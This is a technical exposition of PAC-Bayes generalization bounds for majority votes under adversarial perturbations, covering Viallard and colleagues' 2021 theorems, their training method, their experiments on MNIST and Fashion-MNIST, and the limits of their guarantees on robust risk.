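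$$A_n(H_Q)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D,\ \epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_n\sim\omega_{x,y}}\big[\exists\, j\le n: H_Q(x+\epsilon_j)\neq y\big].$$

To estimate either risk, one draws $n$ perturbations for each of the $m$ training examples, which gives $mn$ perturbed examples. The empirical averaged risk is the fraction of these $mn$ examples that the vote misclassifies. The empirical averaged-max risk is the fraction of the $m$ original examples for which the vote misclassifies at least one of the $n$ perturbed copies.

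### How the three risks compare

For every posterior $Q$ and every $n\ge 1$,

$$R_{\text{avg}}(H_Q)\le A_n(H_Q)\le R_{\text{rob}}(H_Q),$$

and $A_n$ never falls as $n$ grows. To prove this, let $p(x,y)$ be the probability that one draw from $\omega_{x,y}$ makes the vote err on the example $(x,y)$. Once the example is fixed, the draws are independent, so all $n$ of them leave the vote correct with probability $(1-p)^n$. Averaging over examples gives

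$$R_{\text{avg}}=\mathbb{E}[p],\qquad A_n=\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-p)^n\big].$$

With $n=1$ the two are equal. Each additional draw multiplies $(1-p)^n$ by $1-p$, which is at most 1, so $A_n$ never decreases. The second inequality holds for each example separately. If $p=0$, the example contributes nothing to $A_n$. If $p>0$, some perturbation in $B$ causes an error, so the example contributes 1 to the robust risk and at most 1 to $A_n$.

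The averaged, averaged-max and robust risks can differ greatly. Suppose a random perturbation fools the model with probability 0.001 on every input. The averaged risk is then 0.001. The averaged-max risk is $1-0.999^{100}\approx 0.095$ with $n=100$ draws, 0.63 with 1,000 and 0.99 with 5,000. The robust risk is 1, because every input has at least one perturbation that fools the model.

Suppose instead that for one input in a thousand, every perturbation fools the model, and for the rest, none does. The averaged risk is again 0.001, but so are the averaged-max risk and the robust risk. A model that fails on 0.1% of inputs under attack can therefore have the same averaged risk as one that fails on all of them.

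Increasing $n$ brings $A_n$ closer to the robust risk, but a gap can remain. $A_n$ approaches the probability that $p(x,y)>0$, which excludes examples whose harmful perturbations have zero probability under $\omega_{x,y}$. $A_n$ is also at most $n$ times the averaged risk, since $1-(1-p)^n\le np$. In the first case above, this upper bound is 0.1, close to the actual value of 0.095.

### The total-variation term

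The ordering alone does not bound the robust risk from above, so Viallard and colleagues add an inequality that does. Let $\epsilon^*(x,y)$ be a worst perturbation for the example $(x,y)$, meaning one that makes the vote err if any perturbation does. Let $D_{\text{adv}}$ be the distribution of the pairs $(x+\epsilon^*(x,y),\,y)$, and $D_{\text{rand}}$ the distribution of the pairs $(x+\epsilon,\,y)$ with $\epsilon$ drawn from $\omega_{x,y}$. The robust risk is the vote's ordinary error rate on $D_{\text{adv}}$, and the averaged risk is its error rate on $D_{\text{rand}}$.

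The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they never produce the same outcome. Ohnishi and Honorio (2020), in *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, list an inequality that uses it in the way the general PAC-Bayes proof uses the KL divergence. For any function $\varphi$ with values between 0 and 1 and any two distributions $Q$ and $P$,

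$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\,\varphi\le \mathbb{E}_{P}\,\varphi+\mathrm{TV}(Q,P).$$

The reason is that moving from $P$ to $Q$ shifts an amount of probability equal to the distance, and each unit of shifted probability can raise the average of $\varphi$ by at most 1. If $\varphi$ is 1 where the vote errs and 0 elsewhere, the result is

$$R_{\text{rob}}(H_Q)\le R_{\text{avg}}(H_Q)+\mathrm{TV}(D_{\text{adv}},D_{\text{rand}}).$$

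In the first toy case, the vote misclassifies every example from $D_{\text{adv}}$ and 0.1% of those from $D_{\text{rand}}$, so the distance is at least 0.999. The inequality then bounds the robust risk by 1 or slightly more, which is correct but uninformative.

The distance is small if the random perturbation nearly always coincides with the worst one. When the neighbourhoods of different inputs do not overlap, it equals one minus the average probability that $\omega_{x,y}$ draws exactly $\epsilon^*(x,y)$. For a continuous distribution such as uniform noise, this probability is zero and the distance is 1. The distance compares the perturbations as well as whether they cause errors, so it can be large even when the two risks are equal. One cannot calculate it in practice, because it depends on the unknown $D$ and on the worst perturbations, which are intractable to find and change with the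 posterior. The inequality shows when averaged risk is a good substitute for robust risk, but it does not turn a bound on one into a usable bound on the other.

### From the vote to its voters

As with unperturbed data, the proofs bound an average over voters first and then pass to the vote. The voters may again output any number from −1 to +1, and $L_h(x,y)=\tfrac12(1-y\,h(x))$ stands for the linear loss of voter $h$. It gives a Gibbs version of each risk, which unlike an error count has a useful gradient:

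$$r(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\,L_h(x+\epsilon,y),\qquad a_n(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_n}\ \max_{j\le n}\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\,L_h(x+\epsilon_j,y).$$

Theorem 5 of the paper shows that the factor of two still holds, with $R_{\text{avg}}(H_Q)\le 2r(Q)$ and $A_n(H_Q)\le 2a_n(Q)$. The first bound holds because the voters' average loss is at least one half on any perturbed input where the vote errs. The second holds because, if the vote errs on at least one of $n$ perturbed copies, the largest of the $n$ average losses is at least one half.

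### Theorem 6: a bound on the averaged risk

Let $\hat r(Q)$ be the average linear loss over all $mn$ perturbed training examples. Theorem 6 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the examples and their perturbations, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat r(Q)\,\|\,r(Q)\big)\le\frac1m\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{m+1}{\delta}\right],$$

and therefore also

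$$r(Q)\le\hat r(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{m+1}{\delta}\right]}.$$

These are the Seeger and McAllester forms again. The paper prints the KL divergence with its arguments swapped, as $\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\ln\frac{P(h)}{Q(h)}$, but the proof requires the usual definition, $\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}$.

Because of this mistake, a bound computed from the printed formula can look tighter than the theorem allows. For example, if the prior gives two voters weights of 0.999 and 0.001, and the posterior gives each 0.5, the correct divergence is 2.76, but the printed formula gives 0.69.

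The theorem contains $m$, the number of original examples, but not $n$, the number of perturbations per example, which Viallard and colleagues call surprising. For instance, 100 perturbations of each of 5,000 images do not count as 500,000 examples, because the perturbed copies of an image all come from the same original and share its label. If a handwritten 7 looks like a 1, a voter will probably misclassify most of its perturbed copies.

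The variance of the empirical error makes clear how much the copies are worth. Take one fixed voter that outputs −1 or +1, and let $p_h(x,y)$ be the probability that a random perturbation makes it err on $(x,y)$. The variance of its error rate over the $mn$ perturbed examples is

$$\frac1m\left(\mathrm{Var}[p_h]+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_h(1-p_h)]}{n}\right).$$

More perturbations reduce only the second term. The first term reflects how much inputs differ in difficulty, and only more examples reduce it. If every input has the same $p_h$, the first term is zero and the $mn$ copies are as good as independent data. When $p_h$ is always 0 or 1, the second term is zero instead, and a hundred copies of an image contain no more information about the voter than one. A bound that holds for every distribution must also hold in this less favourable case.

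### The chromatic bound

The general PAC-Bayes theorem assumes independent examples, so Viallard and colleagues use a version for dependent data, proved in *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel, 2009). It begins with a dependency graph, with one vertex for every data point and an edge between any two points that depend on each other. One then colours the vertices so that connected vertices have different colours. The points of each colour form an independent sample, to which the usual PAC-Bayes argument applies.

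The price of the dependence is the number of colours. More exactly, it is the fractional chromatic number $\chi^*$, the smallest total weight of such independent groups when a point may belong to several groups with weights that add up to 1. For $M$ data points with the same distribution, the chromatic bound is

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(G_Q)\,\|\,R(G_Q)\big)\le\frac{\chi^*}{M}\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{M+\chi^*}{\delta\,\chi^*}\right].$$

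If the data are independent, one colour is enough and the bound reduces to the usual one. If every point depends on every other, $\chi^*=M$ and the whole data set counts as a single example.

For a general graph, $\chi^*$ is hard to compute, but the graph of perturbed examples is simple. It consists of $m$ separate groups, one for each original example, and edges join all $n$ copies within a group. Any $n$ points that are all joined to one another need $n$ colours, even fractionally. And $n$ colours are enough, because one can give colour $j$ to the $j$-th copy of every example. So $\chi^*=n$ and $M=mn$, and $n$ cancels in both places:

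$$\frac{\chi^*}{M}=\frac{n}{mn}=\frac1m,\qquad \frac{M+\chi^*}{\delta\,\chi^*}=\frac{mn+n}{\delta n}=\frac{m+1}{\delta}.$$

Ralaivola and colleagues had worked out the same graph for time series, where the groups are blocks of consecutive observations. The denominator of their bound also contains the number of blocks but not the block length.

One can follow the proof directly for this colouring. Let $r_h$ be the averaged linear loss of voter $h$, and $\hat r_{h,j}$ its average loss over the $m$ copies with colour $j$. These copies are independent, so the binomial calculation behind the Seeger form gives

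$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{m\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat r_{h,j}\|r_h)}\le m+1$$

for each colour. The average of the $n$ exponentials, one for each colour, has a mean of at most $m+1$ as well. Averaging over the prior and applying Markov's inequality once shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\,\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n e^{m\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat r_{h,j}\|r_h)}\le\frac{m+1}{\delta}.$$

Taking logarithms and changing from $P$ to $Q$ adds the KL divergence, as in the general theorem. Since kl is convex, the distance between the average over all colours and the true value is at most the average of the $n$ distances, and the theorem follows. Applying Markov's inequality to the average avoids the additional $\ln n$ that would appear in the bracket if one proved a separate bound for each colour and split $\delta$ among them.

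Ralaivola and colleagues also prove that, when all colours have the same number of points, the empirical error over the full data is on average at least as close to the true error as the empirical error over one colour. Sampling more perturbations can therefore make the estimate $\hat r(Q)$ more stable, even though the complexity term stays the same.

The binomial calculation of Ralaivola and colleagues applies to losses of 0 or 1, but the linear loss of a real-valued voter can take any value from 0 to 1. A lemma of Maurer's, which Germain and colleagues reproduce, covers these intermediate losses and also replaces $m+1$ with the smaller $2\sqrt m$.

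Theorem 6 also has a shorter proof that needs no graph. Averaging a voter's losses over the $n$ copies of each example gives $m$ independent means between 0 and 1. The 2015 theorem of Germain and colleagues for arbitrary losses in that range therefore applies to these means, with $\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)$ in the bracket. Here $n$ does not enter, because each example supplies one number.

The earlier worked example used $m=5{,}000$, a KL divergence of 5, $\delta=0.05$ and an empirical Gibbs risk of 0.02. If that risk is now measured on perturbed copies, the right-hand side of Theorem 6 is $(5+\ln(5001/0.05))/5000\approx0.0033$. The Seeger form then gives $r(Q)\le 0.034$, and the McAllester form gives 0.061. The vote's averaged risk is at most twice the Seeger value, or about 6.7%. Replacing $m+1$ with $2\sqrt m$ would lower the Seeger value only slightly, to 0.032.

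### Theorem 7: a bound on the averaged-max risk

The averaged-max risk $A_n$ is at most $n$ times the averaged risk, so Theorem 6 already implies a bound on $A_n$. For $n=100$, that bound would be 100 times 6.7%, which is vacuous, so a useful bound on $A_n$ requires a separate theorem.

The obstacle is the order of two operations. PAC-Bayes theorems bound an average over voters of a loss that one can compute for each voter separately. In $a_n(Q)$ the maximum over perturbations comes after the average over voters, so it depends on all the voters together. The proof starts by exchanging the two:

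$$\max_{j\le n}\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\,L_h(x+\epsilon_j,y)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\ \max_{j\le n}\,L_h(x+\epsilon_j,y).$$

The average loss cannot be lower on the right than on the left, because each voter on the right faces its own worst perturbation, while all voters on the left face the same one.

For a fixed voter, the right-hand side involves one number for each training example, the voter's largest loss over that example's $n$ perturbations. These $m$ numbers are independent and identically distributed, and they lie between 0 and 1. This is where the 2015 theorem of Germain and colleagues enters. It allows any loss between 0 and 1, including a maximum over perturbations, and no graph is necessary because the maximum has already reduced the $n$ dependent copies to a single number. With Pinsker's inequality, it gives the first form of Theorem 7: with probability at least $1-\delta$,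 for all $Q$,

$$a_n(Q)\le \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\max_{j\le n}L_h(x_i+\epsilon_{ij},y_i)+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}\right]}.$$

Here $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the $j$-th perturbation drawn for example $i$. Keeping the Seeger form instead of applying Pinsker's inequality would give a tighter bound when the loss is small.

The complexity term again does not contain $n$. Unlike in Theorem 6, however, the risk on the left side of the bound is defined in terms of $n$, and a larger $n$ raises both this risk and the empirical term. A bound computed with $n=100$ therefore does not cover an adversary who gets 1,000 draws.

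Viallard and colleagues consider the first form computationally demanding to optimize, since it requires the loss of every voter on every perturbation. They therefore derive a second form, which contains the loss of the vote as a whole. For a finite set of voters, it isn't obvious that this reduces computation, because the vote on each perturbation still depends on every voter's output.

The second form reuses the total-variation inequality, this time on the $n$ sampled perturbations of one example. For voter $h$ and example $i$, let $\rho_i^h$ be the distribution that puts all its probability on the perturbation with the largest loss for $h$. Let $\pi_i$ be any distribution over the same $n$ perturbations that is common to all voters. Then

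$$\max_{j\le n}L_h(x_i+\epsilon_{ij},y_i)\le \mathrm{TV}(\rho_i^h,\pi_i)+\mathbb{E}_{j\sim\pi_i}L_h(x_i+\epsilon_{ij},y_i).$$

When one averages this over the voters, the last term becomes an average over $\pi_i$ of the voters' mean loss, which is at most the largest mean loss over the $n$ perturbations. Let $\hat a_n(Q)$ be the empirical version of $a_n(Q)$, and let $V(Q)$ be the average of the distance between $\rho_i^h$ and $\pi_i$ over all training examples and over voters drawn from $Q$. The second form is then

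$$a_n(Q)\le \hat a_n(Q)+V(Q)+\sqrt{\frac K2},$$

where $K$ is the complexity term of the Seeger form, so the square root is the same as in the first form.

### What the extra term measures

Because $\rho_i^h$ puts all its probability on a single perturbation, its distance from $\pi_i$ is one minus the probability that $\pi_i$ gives to that perturbation. The inequality holds for every $\pi_i$, so one can choose it after seeing the data. The best choice puts all the probability on the perturbation that is worst for the largest share of voters. The term for example $i$ then equals the posterior weight of the voters for whom a different perturbation is worst.

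Suppose three voters have weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If one perturbation is worst for the first two and another is worst for the third, the term is 0.25. If a different perturbation is worst for each voter, the term is 0.60. The term is zero when the same perturbation is worst for all of them, and also when $n=1$, since there is then only one perturbation to choose from.

The extra term can make the bound very pessimistic. Suppose there are three voters of equal weight and three perturbations of an input, each fooling only one voter, a different one each time. The vote is right by two to one on every perturbation, so the input contributes nothing to the averaged-max risk. It contributes $\tfrac13$ to $\hat a_n(Q)$, because one voter in three errs on each perturbation. The extra term is $\tfrac23$, which brings the total to 1. The first form also gives 1, since every voter errs on its own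 worst perturbation. After doubling, the input contributes 2 to the bound on the averaged-max risk.

Voters with different weaknesses loosen the guarantee in Theorem 7, whereas voters that make different mistakes tighten it in the C-bound. Yet such variety is one reason to expect a vote to resist attack. The loosening tends to be smaller for voters that output only −1 or +1. If such a voter is right on all $n$ perturbations of an input, those perturbations are equally bad for it, so any of them can serve as its worst one. Voters with graded outputs rarely have such ties, and with many perturbations each voter may have a different worst one.

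### Training on the bound

All the terms of the bounds come from data, so an algorithm can minimize them directly. Viallard and colleagues do this in two steps, on two separate parts of the training data. One part, $S'$, supplies the voters and the prior, and the other, $S$, contains the $m$ examples used in the bound.

The voters are small decision trees. Each node computes the probability of sending an input left by applying a learned weight vector to a random half of the input's features. Each leaf has a learned score between −1 and +1, and the tree outputs the expected score over all leaves. Ordinary decision trees use yes-or-no tests, which have no gradient. With probabilities, the output changes smoothly with the weights, which training requires, and with the input, which a gradient-based attack requires.

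The first step produces the voters and the prior. The algorithm starts from random trees with equal weights in the vote. For each batch from $S'$, it attacks the current vote and replaces every example with its perturbed copy. It then adjusts the trees and their weights to lower the average linear loss on these copies, as in ordinary adversarial training. At the end of every epoch, it also attacks the examples in $S$ and measures the risk on the perturbed copies. It keeps the trees and weights from the epoch with the lowest risk.

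This last choice uses $S$, although the prior must not depend on the data in the bound. Viallard and colleagues admit that this may look like cheating, and they correct for it with a union bound. Training for $T$ epochs produces $T$ candidate priors, none of which was trained on $S$. Replacing $\delta$ by $\delta/T$ makes the bound hold for all of them at once, as with the seven candidate priors that Germain and colleagues used in 2009. This adds $\ln T$ to the bracket. With $m=5{,}000$, a hundred candidates would add only $\ln(100)/5000\approx0.0009$ to the right-hand side of Theorem 6.

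In the second step, the algorithm learns the posterior by changing the trees' weights in the vote while keeping the trees fixed. The posterior starts equal to the prior, so the KL divergence is initially zero. For each batch from $S$, the algorithm attacks the current vote, computes the bound on the perturbed batch, and adjusts the weights to lower the bound. A tree gains weight only if the reduction in loss is larger than the increase in KL divergence. At the end, the algorithm keeps the posterior from the epoch with the lowest bound on $S$.

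For Theorem 6, the algorithm minimizes the Seeger form solved for the true risk, with $T(m+1)$ in place of $m+1$. Reeb and colleagues showed in 2018 how to compute the derivative of this quantity. For Theorem 7, the algorithm minimizes $\hat a_n(Q)$ plus the square-root term, with $2T\sqrt m$ in place of $2\sqrt m$.

Both versions draw one perturbation per example on each pass over the data, since later passes draw new ones. With $n=1$, the averaged and averaged-max risks are equal and the total-variation term is zero. The two objectives therefore have the same empirical loss and differ only in how they penalize complexity. Neither objective penalizes voters for having different worst perturbations.

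The attacks in the second step change with the posterior. This is allowed because the theorems hold for every posterior, however it is found. The final certificate requires a new set of perturbations, drawn by attacking the prior's vote, because the perturbation distribution must be fixed in advance. Here $n$ can be larger than 1, in which case the second form of Theorem 7 includes the total-variation term that training ignored.

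## What did the 2021 experiments show, and does the guarantee cover the strongest attack?

On their easiest task, Viallard and colleagues trained a vote whose averaged risk is guaranteed to be at most 6.5%. This guarantee covers one distribution of perturbations, which they had to choose before the vote was final. It does not cover the strongest attack, and in some experiments an attack caused a higher error rate than the bound guaranteed for that distribution.

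### Design of the experiments

The experiments covered six tasks with two classes each. Three used MNIST digits (1 against 7, 4 against 9, and 5 against 6), and three used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing (coat against shirt, sandal against ankle boot, and top against pullover). Each task had about 7,000 images for learning the decision trees and the prior, exactly 5,000 for learning the posterior and computing the bound, and about 2,000 for testing. Both learning steps ran for 20 epochs, and $\delta$ was 0.05.

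The experiments used two attacks. Iterative FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) starts at the image and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. PGD (projected gradient descent) does the same from a random nearby point. The permitted radius was 1 in the $\ell_2$ norm (straight-line distance) or 0.1 in the maximum norm. Each attack took 20 steps of one twentieth of the radius, so an attack that starts at the image reaches the edge only if every step goes in the same direction. In the common CIFAR-10 setup, the steps add up to two and a half times the radius.

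Viallard and colleagues turned an attack into a distribution by attacking each image once and then adding uniform noise between −0.01 and +0.01 to every pixel. They drew this noise $n=100$ times for each image. The 100 perturbations of an image are therefore close copies of one another, and the averaged-max risk measures small variations on a single attack rather than 100 separate attempts.

The 2021 experiments compared votes trained with no defence, with uniform noise inside the permitted radius, and with perturbations from each of the two attacks. The voters were either trees with graded outputs between −1 and +1 or "sign voters", which round each tree's output to −1 or +1. Rounding leaves no useful gradient, so the attacks on sign voters followed the gradient of the unrounded trees. A search aimed directly at the rounded vote might find more errors than the paper reports.

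### Results

These are the results for 1 against 7 with sign voters, the $\ell_2$ norm and a PGD attack. "PGD error" is the test error under plain PGD, without the added noise. The first three columns of figures are for votes trained with Theorem 6, the bound on the averaged risk, and the last two are for votes trained with Theorem 7, the bound on the averaged-max risk.

| Defence | Averaged risk | PGD error | Theorem 6 bound | Averaged-max risk | Theorem 7 bound |
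|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.263 | 0.245 | 0.577 | 0.325 | 0.801 |
| Uniform noise | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.355 | 0.190 | 0.531 |
| PGD | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.065 | 0.025 | 0.143 |

Training against PGD cut the averaged risk more than twelvefold, while the error on unperturbed images rose only from 0.005 to 0.006. Most of this gain comes from adversarial training itself. Viallard and colleagues also trained baseline votes with only the first step of their algorithm, which uses plain PGD and no bound, and the PGD error was 0.027. Training on the bound therefore added a certificate with almost no loss of robustness, but it did not make the vote more robust.

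In the first row, the averaged risk is higher than the PGD error. This is possible even though averaged risk can never exceed robust risk, because PGD error is only a lower estimate of robust risk. The noise may also have pushed some perturbations slightly outside the permitted radius, since the procedure as described adds noise after the attack and does not project the result back inside it.

The bounds in the table include the factor of two for passing from the voters to the vote. Theorem 7 gives much higher values than Theorem 6, mainly because the algorithm uses Theorem 6 in its Seeger form and Theorem 7 in the looser square-root form. With these settings, a vote with no training errors and zero KL divergence would still get a bound of 0.066 from Theorem 7, compared with 0.006 from Theorem 6. Viallard and colleagues attribute the difference to the averaged-max risk being the more pessimistic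 measure, but that explains little of it here, because the two risks are nearly equal. On unperturbed images the risks are identical, at 0.005 for the undefended vote, but the bound is 0.017 from Theorem 6 and 0.099 from Theorem 7.

The other tasks are harder. The next table gives the results for sign voters trained and attacked with PGD in the $\ell_2$ norm:

| Task | Averaged risk | PGD error | Theorem 6 bound | Theorem 7 bound |
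|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 7 | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.065 | 0.143 |
| 5 against 6 | 0.045 | 0.057 | 0.157 | 0.227 |
| Top against pullover | 0.077 | 0.108 | 0.203 | 0.279 |
| Sandal against ankle boot | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.227 | 0.299 |
| 4 against 9 | 0.111 | 0.148 | 0.360 | 0.442 |
| Coat against shirt | 0.306 | 0.389 | 0.768 | 0.847 |

All of these bounds are below 1, but those in the last row are of little use. A classifier that always answers "coat" is wrong half the time, and no perturbation can change its answer, so its robust risk is 0.5. This is lower than the bound either theorem gives for the trained vote in that row.

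### Where the bounds are vacuous

Without a suitable defence, many of the bounds exceed 1 even for sign voters. On the coat-versus-shirt task, the undefended vote has a Theorem 6 bound of 1.386 under PGD in the $\ell_2$ norm. On the 4-versus-9 task in the maximum norm, the Theorem 7 bound reaches 2.213.

Voters with graded outputs perform about as well as sign voters on 1 against 7 when trained and attacked with PGD, with an averaged-max risk of 0.028. Their Theorem 6 bound is also about the same, at 0.064. The first form of Theorem 7 gives a bound of 0.136 for the majority vote of these voters. Viallard and colleagues conclude that no guarantee remains for such votes, but that is true only of the theorem's second form, which contains the total-variation term and gives 1.389.

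The difference between 1.389 and 0.136 implies that the total-variation term is at least 0.63. This term measures how often voters disagree about which of the 100 perturbations is worst. The perturbations differ only by slight noise, so a graded voter's losses on them are probably almost equal, and which is highest is close to arbitrary. The term still counts any difference in the worst perturbation as a full disagreement. Sign voters mostly avoid this problem because their losses are often tied, and the two forms give them similar values, 0.143 and 0.137. The first form is therefore better for computing a certificate.

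### Why the perturbations must be fixed in advance

A PAC-Bayes bound compares the average loss on the training examples with the average loss on new ones, and both averages must use the same perturbation distribution. That distribution can depend on the example and on anything fixed beforehand, including the prior, but not on the posterior, because the algorithm chooses the posterior after seeing all 5,000 examples. If an image's perturbation were designed to fool the final vote, it would also depend on the other 4,999 images, so the perturbed examples would no longer be independent and the proof would fail.

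In an appendix, Viallard and colleagues state this condition and meet it by crafting the certified perturbations against the prior's vote. They use the 5,000 examples to select the prior from 20 candidates. Each candidate has its own perturbation distribution, so replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/20$ corrects for the choice of both the prior and its perturbations.

The certificate therefore applies to an adversary who knows the prior but not the weights learned afterwards. This adversary is weaker than the white-box one assumed in the paper's experiments, who knows the trees, the prior and the posterior. If attacks on the prior's vote mostly exploit a few weak trees, the algorithm can lower the bound by reducing those trees' weights, but a new attack on the resulting vote may exploit other trees. Training guards against this to some extent by attacking the current vote in every batch, but the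 certificate does not measure how well that works.

The guarantee also depends on the chosen attack. The undefended vote for 1 against 7 has a Theorem 6 bound of 0.170 for perturbations from iterative FGSM. Under plain PGD, the same vote errs on 24.5% of the test images, which does not contradict the bound because the bound does not apply to PGD. Noisy PGD perturbations need a separate bound, which is 0.577 for this vote.

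In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024) say that knowing the attacker's strategy in advance is a strong assumption, since real attackers can use many techniques. They are criticizing other bounds, including the 2018 bound of Farnia and colleagues, but the criticism applies here too.

A held-out test can use attacks on the final vote because the vote is fixed before testing. For example, if a fixed attack causes an error rate of 0.028 on 2,000 fresh images, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 0.027. The error under that attack is then at most 0.055 with 95% confidence, which is lower than the PAC-Bayes bound of 0.065 in the first table. Both bounds apply to only one attack, and the held-out test also requires data that could otherwise be used for training.

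### Attack errors above the bound

Viallard and colleagues remark that the error under the classical attacks (plain PGD and iterative FGSM) stays below their bounds, and conclude that the bounds also give "non-vacuous guarantees on the classical risks". They are referring to the results for 1 against 7 and to a plot of all six tasks with sign voters, in which each vote is tested against the attack it was trained against. The remark is correct for these matched cases, since the attack error is below the Theorem 6 bound in all 24 of them (six tasks, two norms and two attacks).

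The paper's appendix also reports the unmatched cases, and in four of those with sign voters the attack error is higher than the Theorem 6 bound. All four involve iterative FGSM in the $\ell_2$ norm and votes that had not trained against an attack:

| Task | Defence | Averaged risk | Theorem 6 bound | Iterative FGSM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 against 9 | None | 0.157 | 0.387 | 0.447 |
| 4 against 9 | Uniform noise | 0.128 | 0.316 | 0.442 |
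| Sandal against ankle boot | Uniform noise | 0.105 | 0.273 | 0.326 |
| 5 against 6 | Uniform noise | 0.052 | 0.119 | 0.122 |

Chance could explain the last row, where the difference is only 0.003, but it is unlikely to explain the others. With about 2,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.027 at 95% confidence, and the first three attack errors exceed their bounds by more than that. Since robust risk is at least as high as the error under any permitted attack, the robust risk of these three votes is very probably above their bounds too.

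These results are consistent with Theorem 6, which bounds the averaged risk, and the averaged risk is less than half the bound in every row. The averaged and attack errors differ so much because some images have only a narrow set of harmful perturbations. Such an image counts fully towards the attack error if the attack finds one of them, but it adds little to the averaged risk if noise usually undoes the attack. The averaged-max risk supports this explanation. For the undefended vote on 4 against 9 trained with Theorem 7, at least one of the 100 noisy copies causes an error on 33.7% of the test images. That is about twice the averaged risk in the table, although the two votes differ slightly. The Theorem 7 bounds exceed the attack error in every case, but for this vote the first form of the bound is 0.776 and the second is 1.137, which is vacuous.

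Even in the matched cases, the attack error often stays below the bound only because the bound is loose. In 11 of the 24, the attack error exceeds half the Theorem 6 bound, so it would exceed the bound without the factor of two. On 4 against 9, trained and attacked with iterative FGSM in the $\ell_2$ norm, the attack error is 0.126, just over half the bound of 0.248. Viallard and colleagues suggest that future work replace the factor of two with something tighter, such as the C-bound. A tighter bound could improve the guarantee on averaged risk, but it would also be more likely to fall below the attack error.

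### The dispute over robust risk

Mustafa and colleagues object that the 2021 method minimizes an upper bound on a lower bound of the adversarial loss. The theorem gives an upper bound on averaged risk. Robust risk is at least as high as averaged risk, so it could exceed that bound. The total-variation inequality could close this gap, but Mustafa and colleagues consider the distance in it very hard to estimate in practice. They conclude that the method, despite its practical success, gives no guarantee on robust risk, which is the adversarial risk over the population.

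The objection is correct, and the four rows above are examples of it. The total-variation distance is hard to estimate, and the distributions used in the experiments create a worse problem. Their added noise is continuous, so the distance is 1 unless the neighbourhoods of different images overlap. When the distance is 1, the inequality only bounds robust risk by the averaged risk plus 1, which is true of any classifier.

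Viallard and colleagues state their theorems only for the averaged and averaged-max risks, and their remark about guarantees on the classical risks rests on the experiments. They present averaged risk as a relaxation of the worst case that an algorithm can estimate by sampling and minimize directly. They argue that the relaxation is not too optimistic because, in the experiments, the averaged risk is usually close to the attack error when the defence matches the attack. This is good evidence that averaged risk is a sensible training objective, but weaker evidence for a guarantee, because the agreement depends on the defence and does not hold for some votes that were not trained against an attack.

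The averaged measure is more convincing when nobody is choosing the perturbations. If a camera adds noise with a known distribution, the quantity to limit is the probability of an error under that noise, and Theorem 6 limits it without considering the worst case. Averaging is a problem only when the theorem is applied to an adversary who can search for the rare harmful perturbation.

This distinction matters for certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning, which Vidot, one of the paper's authors, studies in *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (2022), a doctoral thesis written with Airbus. He describes such certification as not yet achievable. He presents the averaged-risk bounds as a way to improve safety by design, during learning, and adds formal verification after learning as a second contribution. He writes that both comply with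 the first guidance on such systems from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. However, the verification concerns monotony, the requirement that a network's output move in the right direction when certain inputs change, and its case study is estimating braking distance. It therefore does not supply the worst-case guarantee against adversarial examples that the averaged-risk bounds lack.

Later work has tried to include the worst case in the bound. Mustafa and colleagues do this for neural networks with random weights. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) still uses majority votes but applies randomized smoothing, which replaces a classifier's prediction with the class it outputs most often under Gaussian noise. The paper's bound relates the vote's error on new data to the size of the model's weights and to a certified radius,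 a distance within which no perturbation can change the prediction. According to the paper, this radius is the main difference from the 2021 bounds, which average over sampled perturbations.

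## What did earlier certification methods prove about a single input?

The 2021 bounds cover new inputs but only average over sampled perturbations. An older line of research proves the worst case instead, for one input at a time. Suppose a network computes a score $F_j(x)$ for each class $j$ and predicts the class $c$ with the highest score. At a nearby input $x'$, the lead of class $c$ over its closest rival is

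$$s(x')=F_c(x')-\max_{j\neq c}F_j(x').$$

If the lead stays positive for every perturbation in $B$, the adversary cannot change the prediction. A single-input certificate is therefore a proof that the smallest lead over $B$ is above zero. This proof requires a lower bound on the minimum, but an attack gives only an upper bound, because it finds the lead at one perturbation and other perturbations may make it smaller.

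### Exact verification

Most networks that researchers verify use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. While the same neurons stay on, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to minimise. But perturbations can switch neurons on and off.

Integer programming handles this with one yes-or-no variable per neuron. If a neuron's input $a$ can range from $l<0$ to $u>0$, its output $z$ satisfies

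$$z\ge 0,\quad z\ge a,\quad z\le u\,d,\quad z\le a-l(1-d),\quad d\in\{0,1\}.$$

With $d=1$ these constraints force $z=a$, and with $d=0$ they force $z=0$. A solver then finds the smallest lead subject to the constraints of all neurons. Satisfiability solvers work on the same problem written as a logical formula and search for on and off states that allow an error.

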